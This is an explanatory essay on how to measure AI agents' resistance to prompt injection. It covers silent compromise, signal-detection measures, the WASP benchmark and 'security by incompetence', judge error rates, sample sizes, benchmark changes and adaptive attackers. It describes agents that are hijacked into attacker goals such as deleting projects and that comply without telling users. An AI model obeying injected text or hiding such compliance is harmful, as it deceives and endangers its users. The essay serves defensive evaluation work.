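The small model complied with 30% of attacks and the large one with 5%. Silent compromise, in which the agent complies without reporting it, fell from 27% of attacks to 4.8%, so users of the large model are much safer. But when the models did comply, the small one reported it in 10% of runs and the large one in 4%, so a user whose agent has been hijacked is less likely to hear about it from the large model.

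The large model reported 477 of the 1,000 attacks, compared with 100 for the small model, so this result doesn't show that it is worse at noticing them. If it resists nearly everything it notices, the attacks it obeys will mostly be ones it missed. The small model's 300 failures probably include many crude attacks that are easy to spot, while the large model's 50 are the hardest in the set. A fairer comparison would use only attacks that both models obeyed. If the small model also obeyed all 50 and reported just one of them, the apparent decline would disappear.

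The decline could also be due to chance. Two reports in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 4%, a study would need about 280 compromised runs from each model. At a compliance rate of 5%, getting that many from the large model would take about 5,600 attacks, and more if many of them are variations on the same idea. More robust models need more attacks to test because fewer attacks succeed.

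### Counting false alarms

The study needs runs without attacks, because a model that reported an attack in every run would never miss one, but its reports would be useless. Some of these runs should contain harmless but unusual instructions, such as a document with steps that the user wants the agent to follow. If the study also asks models about their internal states, it needs unrelated questions whose answer is clearly no, to detect a general tendency to say "yes".

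Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how willing they are to raise an alarm. Let H be the share of attacked runs that the model reports and F the share of clean runs in which it reports an attack that isn't there. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report.

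Suppose model A reports 80% of attacks and raises false alarms in 20% of clean runs, while model B reports 50% of attacks and raises false alarms in 2%. Model A catches more attacks, but model B is better at telling attacks from ordinary text (its d′ is 2.05, compared with 1.68 for model A). Model B reports fewer attacks because it needs more evidence before it reports one (its c is 1.03, compared with 0 for model A). A developer could probably get more reports from model B by training it to report on weaker evidence, whereas model A would need to get better at recognising attacks.

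A study with few clean runs can't measure d′ well. If a model raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a model that reports half of all attacks, d′ would be 1.88 at a rate of 3% and 3.09 at 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the evidence for an attack varies equally in attacked and clean runs. If the model gives a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, researchers can calculate an AUROC, which doesn't need that assumption.

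### Agents that can't finish the attack

A weak agent may look secure because it can't do what the attacker wants. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured this with working copies of two websites, one like GitLab, where programmers store code, and one like Reddit. It combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing an account's email address, with two simple user tasks and two styles of injection, for a total of 84 cases. A language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

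In *WASP*, attacks diverted agents in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The fairest comparison is between two OpenAI models that ran in the same software, both with instruction-hierarchy training. Attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in 53.6% of cases, and it never completed the attacker's goal. They diverted the more capable o1 in 85.7% of cases, and it completed the goal in 16.7%. GPT-4o-mini's failure to complete any attacker's goal is weak evidence of security, because it also completed only 29.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 70.2% for o1. The paper's later abstract calls the general situation "security by incompetence". *WASP* covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and current agents would probably finish far more of the tasks they start.

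The agent software can also make a model look harder to hijack than it is. In a different agent program, o1 failed even at ordinary tasks because it didn't write its actions in the format the program required. Evtimov and colleagues left those runs out. Including them would probably have made o1 look very hard to hijack.

One solution is to count every diverted agent as compromised, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does on the same benchmark. That is the right measure of susceptibility, but it treats an agent that gets confused as no better than one that deletes a project, so a study should report both how often agents are diverted and how often they complete the attacker's task. It should also give each agent that task openly, as a legitimate request from the user. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

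An agent may also never see the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that agents could complete one of the original benchmark's user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the injection. The paper replaces that task with one in which the right comment depends on the description. Anthropic similarly chooses browser environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

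### Judges that make mistakes

Judging errors matter more as models become more robust. The usual judge in *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini, missed 40% of the compromises that people found and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the other labelled runs. Suppose a judge with those error rates scored two models that really comply with 30% and 5% of attacks. The rates it reported would be:

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.086 ≈ 24%

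0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.086 ≈ 11%

A sixfold difference would look like a twofold one, and nearly three quarters of the second model's recorded failures would be mistakes by the judge. (Error rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the labelled sample favoured hard cases.)

GPT-4o-mini also agreed with its own earlier verdicts only 90.2% of the time when it scored 388 runs a second time. Compared with two judges from other companies, it was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards the rest. A majority vote of the three judges found about 95% of the compromises that people had found, and 93% of the runs it flagged were real compromises.

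If people label a random sample of runs, researchers can estimate how often the judge catches a real compromise (H) and how often it flags a run wrongly (F), and then correct the overall rate:

true rate ≈ (reported rate − F) / (H − F)

The judge that decides whether a reply counts as a report needs the same check. The human labels in *INFUSE* aren't enough for this because they don't distinguish agents that complied openly from agents that complied silently.

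### How many models are enough

The correlation of −0.31 that Dziemian and colleagues found has a wide margin of error because it covers only 13 models. To calculate the margin, statisticians first transform the correlation r, because its own distribution is lopsided:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = −0.31 and n = 13, z is −0.32 and its standard error is 0.316. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.94 to 0.30, and converting back gives correlations from about −0.74 to 0.29.

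The same transformation shows how many models a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.3095)² + 3 ≈ 85

Here 0.3095 is the transformed value of a correlation of 0.3. A study of 13 models would detect a correlation of that size only about one time in six. The true correlation would have to be about 0.7 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

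Collecting more attacks doesn't solve this. The competition's attempts gave quite precise rates for most of the models, but the correlation still rested on 13 data points. Three models from one family also provide less information than three unrelated ones. Since 85 independent models of current quality don't exist, comparisons within families are more practical. They need fewer models because they remove much of the variation unrelated to capability.

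### Changes to the test

Even a well-measured attack success rate can change while the model stays the same. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also began keeping its blocking classifiers on during external tests, so Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests.

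Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the July version, so its answers could have raised the total. But on the September version, attacks on requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded no more often when an older model answered, which makes the new attacks the likelier cause. In the browser test, Opus 5's rate without safeguards instead fell from 3.70% to 2.09% after Anthropic replaced the 129 environments with 110 others. Anyone comparing a new model's September figure with an old model's July figure could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. Anthropic avoided this by retesting older models, which is the only safe way to compare across versions.

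Test runs can also be mislabeled. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had used thinking, because a newer default in Anthropic's programming interface switched it on unless the tester explicitly set it. The July attack success rates for Opus 5 in computer use were 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% supposedly without it, so thinking seemed to make no difference. The corrected September figures showed that attacks succeeded about 20 times as often without thinking. Logging how many reasoning tokens each run used would have exposed the error immediately.

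### From small models to large ones

Developers want to predict a large model's behaviour from smaller ones, which are cheaper to train and test. A small model's low attack success rate is poor evidence that a larger one will resist attacks, unless the study measured separately how often the model starts an attacker's task and how often it finishes. Suppose agents of every size start on half of the attacks they read. If a small agent finishes 7% of what it starts, attackers succeed 3.5% of the time. If a large one finishes 90%, they succeed 45% of the time, even though both agents start equally often. Evtimov and colleagues warn that hijacking may, for this reason, become more effective as agents improve.

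Trends in willingness aren't reliable either, since vulnerability to one attack on search ranking fell and then rose again as Qwen3 models got larger. Extrapolation is safer for a quantity that has stayed flat over a wide range of model sizes, such as the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor. In both cases, the best way to test the trend is to publish a prediction for the next larger model before anyone attacks it.

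### From capability to safety

Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable models score better on safety benchmarks. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. The table gives rank correlations between capability and robustness, so a positive number means more capable models were more robust. The language tests used chat models. The image tests used 63 adversarially trained classifiers, and capability was measured by ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

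| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: reasoning questions written to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by an AI attacker | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks using GCG strings | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
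| Pixel changes calculated to fool the classifier | −0.42 |

All seven tests are called adversarial robustness, but a developer could claim that robustness improves with capability by reporting only the first two, or that it declines by reporting only the next three. The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that capability reduces robustness. With 26 models, the interval for −0.31 is roughly −0.63 to 0.08, and some of the weaker models may have seemed robust because they couldn't produce a useful harmful answer. (The competition's −0.31 is a correlation with attack success, so it suggests that more capable models are more robust.) The 26 models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since done much more to train models against attacks.

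A strong correlation means that the benchmark gives little information beyond the capability score, and Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks publish this correlation. The improvement can still be real, and users benefit if larger models make fewer mistakes on altered text.

Measures of self-monitoring can have the same problem. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. A measure that isolates errors in confidence had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also penalises wrong answers, so a model can improve its score by knowing more, without getting better at judging what it knows.

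Developers sometimes infer a model's risk from its capability, which can be reasonable. In its July card, Anthropic rates Opus 5's alignment risk as very low partly because Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. A less capable model can generally cause less harm on its own initiative. The same reasoning fails for manipulation, because a less capable model may be easier or harder to hijack. Anthropic tests for prompt injection separately.

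### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Testing a model on a fixed list of attacks can prove that it is vulnerable, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because an attacker can write an attack that isn't on the list. The stronger version of Shade beat Opus 5 in about nine out of ten coding attempts, which shows how much a new attacker can change the result.

Fixed and adaptive tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most accurate image classifiers did best on the fixed set of hard photographs but tended to do worse against pixel changes calculated for each classifier. Adversarial training often reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, which probably explains much of this reversal.

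The result of an adaptive test holds only for attackers with about the same skill, access and budget as those in the test. Evaluators should therefore state what kind of attacker their safety judgement assumes, and include the full curve of attack success rate against number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the final success rate is only a lower bound on what a more patient attacker could achieve.

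### From silence to integrity

People may assume that an agent would have mentioned an attack if there had been one. How much its silence is worth depends on how often it reports the attacks that succeed. Take the large model from the invented example, and suppose that 1% of its runs contain an attack and that it raises a false alarm in 1% of clean runs. Before anyone reads its reply, the chance that a given run is compromised is 1% × 5%, or 0.050%. If the reply doesn't mention an attack, the chance is:

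(0.01 × 0.048) / (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.523) ≈ 0.049%

The top line is the chance that the agent obeys an attack and doesn't report it, and the bottom line is the chance that it reports nothing for any reason. The user learns almost nothing from the agent's silence, because the risk is low only because the agent usually resists attacks, and it would be nearly as low if the agent never reported anything. If the agent reported 90% of the attacks it obeyed, the risk when it was silent would be about ten times lower, at 0.005%.

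Researchers would have to measure that 90% against attackers who are trying to keep the agent quiet, as the participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were. An agent's silence is even weaker evidence that it has no backdoor, because the text may contain nothing suspicious for it to report. In either case, a log kept by software that the agent can't change would still show what the agent did.
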